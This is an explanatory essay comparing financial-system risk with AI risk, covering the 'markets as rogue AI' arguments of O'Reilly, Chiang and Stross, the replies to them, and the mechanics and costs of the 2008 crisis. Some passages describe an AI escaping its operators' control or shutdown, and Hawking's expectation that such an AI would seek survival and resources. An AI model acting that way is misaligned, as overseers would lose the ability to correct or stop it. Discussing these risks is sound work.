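# Is the Financial System a Greater Present Threat than AI? Comparing Near-Term and Long-Term Risks

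## What exactly is being compared

The financial system is the network of institutions and markets that moves money from people who have it to people who want to use it. Banks take deposits and make loans, funds invest savings, and traders set prices by buying and selling. When this goes wrong, people who never dealt with the firms at fault can lose their jobs, homes and pensions, as many did after the 2008 crisis. Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which once needed human thought, from recognising faces to writing computer code. People fear that it could cause harms ranging from fraud to human extinction. Some writers conclude that finance is the greater danger today because the damage it has done is documented, while the worst that AI could do is still conjecture.

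That conclusion is hard to assess because "finance", "AI", "greater" and "today" can each mean several things, and the answer depends on which meanings we choose.

### Who and what stands on each side

The term "financial-system actors" covers banks, investment and hedge funds, private lenders, traders, rating agencies (firms that grade how likely a borrower is to repay), and the regulators who oversee them. Regulators are included because a financial disaster often requires both a firm that takes a bad risk and a regulator that allows it. But this makes the category broad. Traders take risks that regulators are supposed to limit, so a complaint about "the financial system" often fits one group much better than the other.

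An economic failure happens when a firm or market can no longer do its financial job, for example when a bank cannot repay its depositors or a market has so few buyers that nobody can sell at a sensible price. An institutional failure is a breakdown in the rules and in the bodies that apply them. Examples include a rating agency that gives its top grade to bad debt because the debt's seller pays its fee, and a supervisor who sees the danger and does nothing.

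Either failure can happen without the other. If a badly run bank fails on a Friday and the deposit insurer pays its customers on Monday, the institutions have worked. When people call finance a threat to society, they usually mean systemic risk, the risk that the failure of some institutions or markets spreads until the whole financial system stops working. Predatory lending and fraud can do a lot of harm even without systemic risk.

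"Advanced AI" means AI systems, existing or expected, that match or exceed skilled people across most intellectual work. A program that clones a voice for a telephone scam does not meet that standard, so the scam counts as a harm from AI but not, strictly, from advanced AI. A comparison can go wrong if it conflates the two.

The comparison also sets financial-system actors, which are people and organisations, against advanced AI, which is a technology. A fair comparison would set banks against AI companies, or risky loans against risky software. The mismatch matters little when counting losses, but a lot when deciding who is at fault.

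### Four meanings of "greater threat"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five technical uses of the word "risk", including an unwanted event that may or may not occur, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its severity. "Banks are a greater risk than AI" could use the word in any of these senses. The dispute over finance and AI mostly involves four readings of the claim: harm already done, expected loss this year, the worst possible harm, and blame.

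**Harm already done.** Finance has caused far more harm than AI so far, but it has had centuries in which to cause crashes, while advanced AI has had a few years at most. Past losses are evidence about risk rather than risks themselves, and they are good evidence only to the extent that the future resembles the past. A new technology has a short record of harm whether it is safe or deadly.

**Expected loss this year.** Expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do, summed over the possible events. The sense is fairly young as a meaning of "risk": according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it entered risk analysis with a study of nuclear reactor safety in 1975. Some figures from the same entry make a small example. Suppose that a town faces two dangers this year, a faulty crane with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing one person and a weak dam with a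 1 in 100,000 chance of killing fifty. Then:

- crane: 1/1,000 × 1 = 0.001 expected deaths
- dam: 1/100,000 × 50 = 0.0005 expected deaths
- both together: 0.0015 expected deaths

By this measure the crane is twice as great a threat as the dam.

Measured by the worst possible harm, the dam is fifty times the greater threat. Many people would rather fix the dam first. According to the encyclopedia, this preference is incompatible with a rule of minimising expected deaths, as long as every death counts the same. Some critics consider this a flaw in the rule.

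A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to people on a worldwide scale, such as the death of a tenth of humanity (roughly 800 million people today). An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The main difference is whether recovery is possible. If a plague killed a tenth of humanity and the survivors rebuilt, it would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. A worldwide tyranny that never ended might be existential even if it killed few people.

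Ranking threats by their worst possible harm ignores probability, so any scenario that ends in extinction, however far-fetched, would outrank every disaster that has happened. AI looks like the greater threat by this measure, because it is much easier to describe how AI could cause extinction than how a banking crisis could.

**Blame.** Often the complaint is about who creates the danger, with what intentions, and who profits. The encyclopedia contrasts throwing a brick from a high building at somebody with throwing it off without checking whether anyone is below. The two acts differ morally in a way that a calculation of probabilities does not obviously capture. Much of the anger at banks is of this kind. The firms kept the gains from their risks and left a share of the losses to the public. Economists call such losses externalities, meaning costs that an actor imposes on others and does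 not pay.

Blame is a poor basis for ranking finance above AI, because critics bring the same charge against AI companies. In *Oppenheimer, Inc*, the business commentator Scott Galloway (2026) describes AI as another case in which a few players take enormous gains while the public bears the risk of harm. Company risk managers have a neutral term, "transfer," for passing a risk to someone else. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) lists it as one of a firm's four options for handling a hazard, along with tolerating it, treating it, and terminating the activity behind it. Transferring a risk can work well for the firm, but it doesn't help society as a whole.

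Banks could deserve more blame than AI companies and still be the smaller danger, or the reverse. The first two readings can also lead to different answers, because a quiet year for banks doesn't improve their historical record.

### What "near-term" runs together

The comparison also treats finance as a present or near-term problem and advanced AI as a long-term one. AI researchers have long used the same two labels to sort issues within their own subject. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that people use them to mean when an issue arises, what sort of AI it involves, how well it is understood, how much is at stake and how long the consequences last. A single definition can mix these meanings. Miles Brundage's 2017 guide to careers in AI policy, one of their examples, defines near-term issues by date, as those society is grappling with today, but long-term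 issues by level of technology, as those that arise only, or to a much greater extent, once AI is far more advanced.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had already criticized the split in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Cambridge institute where Ó hÉigeartaigh was executive director, they called the division into two camps a mistake and asked for more attention to what connects the two. Yet the phrases that Prunkl and Whittlestone quote from the article show how hard the habit is to break. The article contrasts immediate challenges that have "fairly clear players and parameters" with "longer-term concerns and opportunities that are less certain", as though a harm that is close must also be well understood.

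Prunkl and Whittlestone propose replacing the two labels with four dimensions, each a matter of degree: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects come, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. How advanced the AI is has no counterpart in banking, and extremity is the same as the worst-harm reading above. Splitting timing in two also helps when comparing AI with finance, because a harm can start tomorrow and last a century. That leaves three questions about any threat: when the harm arrives, how certain it is, and how long it lasts.

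People who confuse these end up arguing past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument, which was about danger, never assumed they would come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about whether work on the problem was important and feasible at that point.

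Four examples show how little the answers to the three questions depend on one another.

| Example | When does the harm arrive? | How certain is it? | How long does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank run | Within hours or days of the first rush | The process is well understood; the date and the bank are hard to predict | Weeks if contained, years if it spreads |
| AI-assisted fraud today | Already here | Certain to occur; the total is unclear | Often for good, for a victim who never recovers the money |
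| Loss of control of an AI within five years | Soon, if at all | Very uncertain | Anything from days to forever |
| Slow erosion of institutions | Gradually, from now on | Plausible but hard to measure | Decades or more |

A bank lends most of its deposits out for years while promising to repay depositors on demand. If too many depositors withdraw at once, the bank has to sell assets quickly and at a loss, which can ruin even a sound bank. Each depositor therefore has a reason to withdraw before the others. Because banks have failed many times, regulators can estimate how often they do.

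There are far fewer cases of the entire financial system collapsing than of smaller financial harms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the world economy, along with the climate, among the unique complex systems that are unpredictable in important respects. The certainty people attribute to financial harm applies mainly to its smaller, more frequent forms.

AI is clearly being used for fraud, but even this harm is hard to measure. The FBI counted AI-related scams separately for the first time in its report on internet crime in 2025. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) gives the totals as 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. The FBI thinks this may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The bureau could confirm AI use in only $632 million, about 7 per cent, of the $8.6 billion that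 victims lost to investment scams that year. Victims may not be able to tell whether a voice on the telephone was synthetic.

Losing control of an AI means that the system acts against its operators' wishes and they can neither correct it nor shut it down. Loss of control within five years would be a near-term risk without the certainty usually associated with one, because nobody has a long run of cases from which to estimate its probability, whatever one makes of recent incidents. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics and had left Google to speak freely about AI, still put machines "taking over" among the longer-term problems in an interview that Galloway quotes. He called people who were sure of a takeover crazy, and said the same of people who were sure that all would be fine. Galloway, writing in September 2026, reports a widespread belief among researchers in a "non-zero"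 chance of an extinction-level event in the near future, but a one-in-a-million chance is also non-zero, so the phrase gives little indication of the probability.

A risk can be uncertain without being unlikely. Someone who puts the chance of rain tomorrow between 0.1 and 0.4 is uncertain about it but still has good reason to take an umbrella. Sætra and Danaher chart AI risks by likelihood and impact. Purely as an illustration, they place runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact, and bias in automated decisions at very high likelihood and lower impact. The chart has no time axis, so runaway AI would appear in the same place whether it were due next year or next century, but in the text they describe its timing and likelihood together, as "long-term and low probability".

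The erosion of institutions could begin soon, with ordinary AI systems, and outlast those systems by decades. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* describes several ways this could happen. Fake online personas could corrupt the shared information that democracies rely on, power could concentrate in a few technology companies, and frequent changes across many sectors could strain the treaties that hold international law together. Finance could also erode institutions if repeated bank bailouts convinced voters that the rules do not apply to the rich. In both cases, the harm would be hard to trace to its cause, because courts, newspapers and parliaments weaken for many reasons at once.

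The one connection between time and certainty is that waiting tends to bring knowledge. The Cambridge piece cites the Collingridge dilemma: a technology's effects are hard to predict before it has developed, and by the time they are clear it is often too late to change them. It suggests a compromise of studying effects about 5 to 15 years ahead, which are close enough to ground in current trends and far enough off to change. Waiting is more dangerous when the harm would last longer, because regulators can study a bank run and rewrite the rules before the next one, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction.

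People who agree on all three answers could still rank the threats differently. Prunkl and Whittlestone point out that some people believe we have a special duty to those alive today, while others believe we have a duty to put the worst off first. The first group may care much more about when a harm arrives than about whether it lasts three centuries, while the second may first want to know whether the loss falls on shareholders or on families who rent.

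## The argument that financial markets already act like an uncontrolled AI

In 2017 the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly and the science fiction writers Ted Chiang and Charles Stross gave similar answers to people who worried about runaway AI. They argued that a runaway AI already exists, in the form of companies and the markets that finance them. O'Reilly's version is the most relevant to a comparison between finance and AI, because only he built his case mainly on finance.

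### O'Reilly's "first rogue AI"

O'Reilly's *Our Skynet Moment*, a chapter of his book *WTF?*, argues that the market has turned on the people who made it, much as the AI Skynet does in the *Terminator* films. O'Reilly bases this on a third kind of AI, which he adds to the two that experts usually distinguish. Narrow AI does one task, such as recognising faces, and general AI could apply its intelligence to any problem. His third kind, hybrid AI, consists of people and algorithms working together, as when Google turns the behaviour of billions of users into search results. The market is a much older example, since a price combines the judgments of everyone who buys and sells.

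Programmers train an AI to maximise some measure of success, which O'Reilly calls a fitness function. He asks who chose the market's. After the Second World War, Western governments aimed at full employment. Workers who could easily find another job could demand higher pay, employers raised prices to cover it, and in the 1970s governments made low inflation the goal instead. Companies' goals changed at about the same time. In 1970 the economist Milton Friedman argued in the *New York Times Magazine* that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits. In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling pointed out that managers who run a company for its owners have reasons to serve their own interests. Readers of that paper concluded that companies should pay managers mostly in shares, which gave managers a personal reason to put the share price first. Then in 1981 Jack Welch, the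 head of General Electric, announced that the company would no longer keep businesses with low profit margins or slow growth, even if they gave a town useful jobs. O'Reilly dates the market's takeover as a machine from that speech.

O'Reilly believes Friedman, Jensen, Meckling and Welch all meant well, which is partly why he thinks the comparison with AI fits. In a follow-up article, *What’d I miss?*, he compares algorithms to the genies of Arabian myth, whose owners make badly worded wishes and regret them. He admits there that calling capital markets the first rogue AI is "an extravagant claim", but he stands by it.

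He turns next to financial products that bankers could build with computers but could not understand or check. Before 2008, banks sold collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pool the payments on many loans, often mortgages, and divide them into slices called tranches. The borrowers' money goes to the holders of the top tranche first, and the holders of the bottom tranche take the first losses. A tranche's value depends on how many borrowers default and whether they default at the same time. John Thain, who had run the investment bank Merrill Lynch, said in 2009 that modelling one tranche of one CDO correctly took about three hours on one of the fastest computers in the United States. He doubted that many people had understood what they were doing with these securities.

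O'Reilly finally claims that the system does harm even when it works as designed. A manager whose pay depends on the share price gains by cutting wages, because lower costs mean higher profits. The manager also gains when the company buys back its own shares. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year and has 100 million shares, so it earns $1 a share. If it buys and cancels 10 million shares and profits hold steady, it earns about $1.11 a share without selling any more products. O'Reilly cites the economist William Lazonick, who found that Fortune 500 companies spent $3.4 trillion on buybacks from 2004 to 2013, or 51 per cent of their profits. Another 35 per cent went to dividends, leaving 14 per cent to reinvest. A chief executive who objects may not last long. The writer Douglas Rushkoff told O'Reilly that the head of a very large American company broke down in tears as she described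 trying to give weight to social value. Investors had punished the company so quickly that she had to reverse course.

O'Reilly is more convincing about the goal financial markets pursue than about the damage they cause. He reports that wages fell from nearly 54 per cent of American GDP in 1970 to 44 per cent in 2013, while corporate profits rose from about 4 per cent to nearly 11. Those figures fit his argument, but foreign competition or automation could also explain them. He also describes bankers who sold customers securities designed to fail, and owners who paid themselves more than their firm was worth and left the creditors with its debts. These are frauds and failures of supervision that better rules might have stopped, rather than examples of a system working as designed.

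His argument is also very broad. He writes that the trouble lies in a rule that companies everywhere follow, rather than in Wall Street itself, so a closed factory counts against "the market" even if no bank was involved. The economist Laura Tyson warned him over dinner not to overstate the role of financial markets, since small businesses provide most jobs. He took her remark as a reminder of how far the ideal of maximising profit had spread beyond the markets, but he could answer almost any counterexample that way.

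### Runaway capitalism and slow AI

Chiang's BuzzFeed essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* criticizes the technology industry. It starts from an example of Elon Musk's, in which an AI built to pick strawberries keeps improving itself until it decides to turn the whole surface of the Earth into strawberry fields. Chiang writes that most people find this absurd, but he suspects that technologists take it seriously because their own companies behave that way, growing as fast as they can and destroying competitors until they have a monopoly. He argues that the strawberry picker and corporations both lack insight, by which he means the ability to step back and ask whether what you are doing is a good idea. The people in charge of corporations presumably have it, he writes, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it.

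Chiang's essay hardly mentions banks. Its closest example of financial harm is Uber's scheme to recruit drivers, in which the company persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the payments from their earnings. Chiang worried most about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon. He asked only that companies think harder about how they practise capitalism, and didn't want to abolish it.

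Charles Stross (2017), speaking at a computer congress in Leipzig, traced the idea back to corporations, which he called "very old, very slow AIs". He noted that since 1844 British law has let people create one by paying a fee. A corporation is artificial, has goals, and is treated as a person by the law. It can also replace any of its human parts, including the chief executive. Stross compared corporations to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which ends up turning all the metal in the solar system into them. Real companies make different things, such as cars or beer, but they all need revenue or they fail. AI researchers use the term instrumental convergence for this tendency of agents with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones. Stross's main example was the car industry, which he said, together with the oil, road-building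 and insurance businesses around it, kills about 1.25 million people a year as a side effect of selling cars.

*Four short links* (2018), a link roundup from Tim O'Reilly's company, misleadingly summarized Stross's talk as "don't worry about AI" and described corporations as having a single goal. Stross had said that they have several, including profit, expansion and whatever the person in charge happens to want. He doubted that human-like AI was coming soon, but he also thought that the law, which struggles to control companies, would do even worse against a true AI.

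### What Hawking said

Journalists have treated the physicist Stephen Hawking the same way. In October 2015 he answered questions from Reddit users in a session that Fortune (2015) had reported would be about AI. One article about the session was HuffPost's *Stephen Hawking Says We Should Really Be Scared Of Capitalism, Not Robots*. When he died in March 2018, Boing Boing's *Stephen Hawking's final words to the internet* (2018) repeated in its headline the claim that the danger is capitalism, not robots.

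Hawking made no such comparison. He was asked whether automation would cause mass unemployment, and he replied that if machines produce everything people need, the outcome depends on how people distribute it. Everyone could live in luxury if the owners shared the wealth, or most people could end up miserably poor if the owners lobbied successfully against redistribution. He thought the trend so far was towards the second outcome. World Socialism's *Cooking the Books* concedes that Hawking never used the word "capitalism" but adds that he "might as well have done". That is a fair reading of this one answer, which is about who owns the machines.

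Hawking worried about the machines as well as their owners. In the answers that Tegmark (2015) reprinted in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, he told a teacher that the real risk with AI "isn't malice but competence". His example was someone building a hydroelectric dam, who has nothing against ants but will still flood the anthill. He told a recent graduate that human-level AI would probably be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. He warned that an AI that could design better AI might end up further above us in intelligence than we are above snails. He also expected an extremely intelligent AI to try to survive and gather resources, because both would help it reach whatever goal it had.

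### The argument in five premises

O'Reilly, Chiang and Stross do not set out their case step by step. The strongest argument for putting finance ahead of AI has five premises:

1. Finance does great harm now.
2. The harm that advanced AI might do is speculative.
3. We should deal with actual harm before speculative harm.
4. Concern about AI displaces concern about finance.
5. The two threats are separate.

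The argument depends heavily on premise 3, and there is a decent case for that premise. People who are already suffering have an immediate claim on help. We can also check whether a banking reform worked, but nobody can fully test a remedy for a disaster that has never happened, so effort spent on such a remedy may achieve nothing.

How many of the premises someone needs depends on what they want to conclude.

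| Conclusion | Premises needed |
|---|---|
| Finance deserves serious effort | 1 |
| Finance has done more harm so far than advanced AI | 1 and 2 |
| We should deal with finance before AI | 1, 2, 3 and 5 |
| People should spend less time worrying about AI | All five |
| Finance has the larger expected loss | Does not follow, even from all five |
| Advanced AI is safe | Does not follow, even from all five |

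None of the premises gives a probability, so we can't infer from them which expected loss is larger. Premise 3 is only about what to do first.

Premise 3 is also weak when a problem takes a long time to solve. Hawking told the graduate that it might take decades to work out how to make AI beneficial, so researchers should start at once rather than "the night before the first strong AI is switched on". Because there will always be some actual harm to deal with, a strict rule of putting it first would mean that nobody ever started on prevention.

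Premise 2 can go out of date. Chiang supported it in 2017 by saying that robots were still a long way from being able to walk into your kitchen and scramble some eggs. He rejected the most cynical version of premise 4, which holds that technology companies warn about AI to distract people from what the companies do with their data. He reasoned that Mark Zuckerberg had the most to gain from such a trick but was "pretty complacent about AI".

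The analogy makes premise 5 hard to believe. If the market is a hybrid of people and algorithms, as O'Reilly thinks, then better algorithms make the market more powerful, and the two threats partly overlap. Downes.ca's *Ted Chiang* quotes a later interview in which Chiang said that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism, and that technology and capitalism have become hard to tell apart. According to Time, he has also argued that AI will tend to widen inequality and weaken workers unless the economy's structure changes. Someone who believes this has good reason to worry about companies that use AI, but can't easily rank capitalism and AI as separate dangers.

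### Whether the likeness is evidence about AI

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander answered Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, a January 2018 post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He accepts that capitalism and a superintelligent AI would both be what he calls non-human optimisers, processes that push relentlessly towards one result. He puts evolution and electoral politics in the same category. The people who make up Facebook know that users value friendships away from the screen, but the company has no incentive to act on this, and a future AI might similarly know what people value and have no incentive to act on it. Alexander rejects the step from this likeness to the conclusion that fears about AI are absurd, because a fusion power plant would also resemble a star in many ways, and nobody thinks this shows that we will never build one.

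He also objects to the suggestion that Silicon Valley has projected its own character on to AI. He says the worry began with Nick Bostrom, at Oxford, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that the technology industry took it up later. Even if the suggestion were right about the industry, he argues, it would not settle whether AI is dangerous. Film stars campaign against global warming, and the appalling behaviour of some people in Hollywood does not change the fact that carbon dioxide warms the planet.

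The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström agreed with Alexander. In *Two excellent contemporary writers*, Häggström (2018) reads Chiang's essay as arguing that only capitalism poses a real danger, because capitalism exists and superintelligent AI does not. Häggström calls this a non sequitur. The dangers of a technology can be worth studying before it exists, just as engineers should check a bridge's design before building it.

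Some of Alexander's readers replied that he had missed the point. One commenter, komponisto, wrote that Chiang was really arguing that capitalism is dangerous for the kinds of reasons billionaires give for fearing AI. On this reading, Chiang's argument doesn't require an opinion about AI, and the comparison is only meant to get people who fear a strawberry-picking AI to look at Uber.

That defence works for most of the essay, but Chiang does assess AI in places. He grants that the doomsayers are probably sincere but says their fears need not reflect a real threat, and he tells readers not to worry about DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He offers little support for this beyond the remark about eggs and the complaint that superintelligence is poorly defined. He writes that it could as easily be a kindly genie or a mathematician that only proves theorems. Another commenter answered that if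 it could take any of a billion forms, supposing that most of them were safe would show a lack of imagination. The mathematician isn't obviously safe either, because a machine whose only goal was to prove theorems could prove more of them with more computers, and Hawking's point about resources would apply.

Chiang later made a fuller case. According to Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he argued that the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which programs endlessly design better versions of themselves, looks less plausible the more closely one examines its assumptions. This argument is about AI and doesn't depend on any claim about capitalism, which is the kind of argument Alexander and Häggström found missing in 2017.

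If anything, the likeness is a slight reason to be more concerned about AI. Companies consist of people, who mostly share our values, yet all three writers think companies still do great harm in pursuit of a crude goal. A machine without people would lack that safeguard. But people also bring greed and vanity to a company, and a machine need not have either.

### How far the likeness goes

Trading is fast. O'Reilly reports that programs make more than half of all stock market trades and that some traders profit from a lead of about a millisecond. In the Flash Crash of 2010, the Dow Jones index lost about 1,000 points in 36 minutes. But the change O'Reilly blames for most of the damage took eleven years, from Friedman's article to Welch's speech, and it happened in public, so opponents had plenty of time to object. "Slow" is the right word for this side of capitalism. An AI that improved itself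 as Hawking described might give much less warning, although the difference in speed would be smaller if Chiang is right about the intelligence explosion.

The strawberry-picking AI has one goal, but the people who trade in a market have many. O'Reilly's list of them includes pension funds with obligations to meet and corporate raiders looking for a quick profit, though he thinks the share price unites them. He also praises firms that prosper without serving outside shareholders, such as REI, an outdoor-equipment cooperative with six million members, and Vanguard, a fund manager owned by its own funds. An AI that directed everything toward a single goal would leave no room for such exceptions. But nobody knows whether advanced AI would do that. Hawking said a designed AI could in principle have any goals. A world of many AIs with rival owners might look somewhat like a market.

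A bigger difference is that the financial system depends on human labour. O'Reilly concedes that his machine "still depends on its partnership with humans", and this limits how far it can go. A bank needs staff, depositors and borrowers. Staff can refuse an order, go on strike or talk to a journalist. Companies that impoverish their workers also lose customers, as the investor Nick Hanauer argued in a talk. An AI that could run its own factories and power stations would have no such reason to keep people alive or well. The difference may not last, since corporations are automating too. Stross says they relied entirely on human employees for their internal work for a century and a half, but have been replacing that work with software at a growing pace this century.

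Governments can also regulate markets, and O'Reilly's history suggests that they can change an economy's goals. They replaced the goal of full employment with low inflation, and the US Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker had controlled inflation by the early 1980s, though this caused high unemployment. "Uncontrolled" is therefore too strong a word for the market, and "badly controlled" is often more accurate. For example, a 1993 US law limited the ordinary pay of top managers, but companies responded by paying them even more in shares, which strengthened the incentive that O'Reilly criticizes.

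Stross describes two common ways regulation fails. Regulators of a complicated industry tend to come from it and may go easy on former colleagues, and new rules tend to arrive late. The European Union's rule on website cookies took effect in 2011, by which time companies had found other ways to track people. Still, he credits regulators with making cars much safer than they were in the 1950s, when seat belts were not standard. He expects the law to do worse against a true AI because the AI would change faster than courts and parliaments can act. Until an AI escapes its owners, however, it belongs to a company, and a government can start controlling it with the licences, inspections and fines it already uses on banks.

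## How private financial risk becomes a public crisis, and what crises have cost

The first premise of the case against finance is that it does great harm now, and the strongest evidence for this comes from banking crises. The crisis of 2007–09 shows how private risks become public losses, and economists have tried to estimate its total cost.

### How a small loss becomes a large one

Banks mostly invest other people's money. Suppose a bank owns loans and securities worth $100. It borrowed $97 of this from depositors and other lenders, and the remaining $3, its capital, belongs to the shareholders. If the assets lose 3 per cent of their value, the capital is gone and the bank has failed. Using borrowed money to hold more assets is called leverage, and it is often measured as total assets divided by capital, which here is about 33. Shareholders like leverage because it also multiplies gains.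 If the assets earn 1 per cent after costs, the shareholders earn 33 per cent on their capital.

A bank can be in trouble long before its capital runs out. A bank with 100 of assets and 3 of capital has leverage of about 33. After a loss of 1, it has 99 of assets and 2 of capital, and its leverage rises to almost 50. To get back to 33 without raising new capital, it has to shrink to about 67 of assets, so a 1 per cent loss forces it to sell almost a third of what it owns. If several banks hold similar assets and sell at the same time, buyers are scarce and the price drops. The lower price reduces the capital of every other bank that holds those assets, including banks that made no bad loans, and some of them have to sell too. These losses are an externality of sales that are sensible for each bank individually.

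Lenders can bring a bank down even faster. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard model of a bank run in 1983. In a simplified version, a hundred people deposit $1 each and the bank lends out the $100. Borrowers will repay $150 in two years, but if the bank sells the loans today, it gets only 80 cents on the dollar. Depositors can withdraw their $1 at any time or wait and share whatever the loans pay.

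- If 20 people withdraw early, the bank sells $25 of loans to pay them. The other 80 later share $112.50, or about $1.41 each, so they did well to wait.
- If everyone withdraws at once, the bank raises only $80. The first 80 people in the queue get their dollar and the last 20 get nothing. Anyone who had decided to wait would get nothing either.

Each depositor is better off withdrawing their money if the others will withdraw theirs, and leaving it in the bank otherwise. Either outcome sustains itself once people expect it, so a rumour can be enough to start a run even when the bank's loans are no worse than before.

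A government guarantee removes depositors' reason to run. In the model it may cost nothing, because depositors who are sure of their money don't rush to withdraw it. But they also stop caring what the bank does with it. This creates moral hazard, the incentive to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. Suppose our bank can make a bet with an even chance of winning 10 or losing 13. On average the bet loses 1.5, but the shareholders either win 10 or lose their stake of 3, so they gain 3.5 on average. If the bet fails, lenders bear the other 10 of the loss, or taxpayers do if the government steps in. Lenders who feared this loss would charge the bank more or refuse to lend, but they have no reason to if they expect a rescue.

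Few people would believe a government that promised never to rescue a bank, because once a run has started, letting it spread usually looks worse than paying to stop it. Each rescue gives lenders more reason to expect another.

### From mortgages to a run

American house prices more than doubled between April 1996 and April 2006. While prices were rising, a risky mortgage looked safe because a borrower who fell behind could sell the house for more than the debt. Many lenders also had less reason to check whether borrowers could repay, because they would soon sell the mortgages to firms that pooled them and divided the payments into tranches, as in the CDOs described earlier.

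The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, later reviewed research on the crisis. Its *Financial Regulatory Reform* (2013) lists this weaker incentive among the likely causes, and adds that repackaging made it hard to see how large the losses might be and who would bear them. Rating agencies were supposed to help investors with that problem, but their models of mortgage securities rested on faulty assumptions.

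Financial firms relied increasingly on short-term debt to fund these securities, which might have done less damage with long-term funding. Some firms borrowed overnight, with the securities as collateral, and expected to renew the loan every morning. This resembled taking deposits, except that the lenders were institutions with large sums at stake and no deposit insurance. A nervous lender could refuse to renew the loan or lend less against the same securities. If it had been lending $98 against securities worth $100 and now offered only $90, the borrower had to find the other $8 immediately.

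House prices peaked in April 2006 and had fallen by nearly 29 per cent when the recession ended in June 2009. Mortgage defaults began to rise in 2006, and by mid-2007 the losses were making investors doubt other kinds of debt. Banks became reluctant to lend to one another that August. Outsiders could not tell which firms were in danger, so they had reason to avoid sound ones too. In September 2008 the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies chartered by Congress to buy mortgages from lenders. The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt the same month, and short-term lending largely stopped.

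By then the forced sales had affected people's savings. A large pension fund told GAO that it had to sell shares at depressed prices because it needed cash. Businesses and households with no connection to mortgage securities found it harder to borrow, so they spent less, and their suppliers laid people off. American employers cut more than 8.7 million jobs during the recession, and unemployment peaked at about 10 per cent in October 2009. The net worth of the median family fell by nearly 39 per cent between 2007 and 2010, although part of that wealth had existed only because house prices were too high.

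### What the crisis cost in lost output

American GDP, the value of everything the economy produces, fell by nearly 5 per cent between December 2007 and June 2009 and returned to its earlier level by the third quarter of 2011. These figures understate the cost of the crisis, because without it the economy would have grown in those years. Economists estimate the gap between actual GDP and the path it would have followed. Nobody can observe that path, and most of the disagreement about the cost comes from how economists estimate it.

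GAO reviewed other people's estimates and concluded that the losses could range from a few trillion dollars to over $10 trillion. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) gave a figure near the low end, $5.7 trillion. It added up the yearly gaps between actual output and the economy's potential, meaning what it could produce with labour and capital in normal use, and assumed that the gap would close by 2018. But the CBO also thought that financial crises lower an economy's potential, and a gap measured from the lowered potential leaves out that part of the damage. Some studies of earlier crises found that output never caught up and that total losses exceeded a year's GDP. GAO calculated that if the same happened after 2007, the cost could exceed $13 trillion.

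Atkinson, Luttrell and Rosenblum (2013), in *How Bad Was It?*, a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, estimated the lost output at $6 trillion to $14 trillion, or 40 to 90 per cent of one year's GDP. They compared the economy with three paths it might have followed without the recession. For the highest, they assumed that output per person would have kept growing at 2.1 per cent a year, its rate from 1984 to 2007. For the middle one, they used output per working-age adult to allow for an ageing population, and for the lowest, they removed the recession's effect from Congressional Budget Office projections. They forecast that the economy would return to each path in the early 2020s, and discounted future losses by 3.5 per cent a year because people value consumption now more than consumption later.

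They also asked whether there would have been a recession without the financial crisis. Oil prices reached a record in 2008, and their model suggested that this alone would have caused a mild downturn like the one in 2001. Attributing that part of the downturn to oil lowers the estimated cost of the financial crisis by about $2 trillion. They weren't sure this adjustment was right, because investors leaving property may have helped push up oil prices.

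Their second method gave a much larger number. In theory, people base their spending on the income they expect over their lifetimes, so a lasting drop in spending suggests they now expect to be poorer. By the time of the paper, spending per working-age adult was 8.4 per cent, or about $5,000 a year, below its old trend. At a 3.5 per cent interest rate, losing that much every year is equivalent to losing about $149,000 today. Across the population, the loss is $30 trillion, or about half that at 7 per cent. Atkinson and colleagues trusted this method less. Some people may have spent less only because they couldn't borrow, and some pre-crisis spending came from households borrowing against overpriced homes.

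Five years later, Barnichon, Matthes and Ziegenbein (2018), in *The Financial Crisis at 10*, tried to separate the effect of the crisis from everything else that slowed the economy. They measured financial stress by the extra interest companies pay on their bonds compared with the government, after subtracting compensation for the risk of default. When this premium is high, investors have become less willing or able to bear risk. Using data from 1973 to 2006, they estimated how GDP usually responds to a jump in the premium, then simulated 2007 and 2008 without the jump. In the simulation, GDP fell by 1.5 per cent, a mild recession.

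At the end of 2017, real US output was about 12 percentage points below the path that the Congressional Budget Office had projected in 2007. Barnichon and colleagues simulated the economy without the financial crisis and found a gap of 5 points, so they attributed the other 7 to the crisis. They valued the loss at $70,000 for every American. This figure assumes a discount rate of 5 per cent and a permanent loss of $3,500 a year, which is 7 per cent of the 2007 GDP per person of $50,000.

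| Estimate | Path without the crisis | How long the loss lasts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
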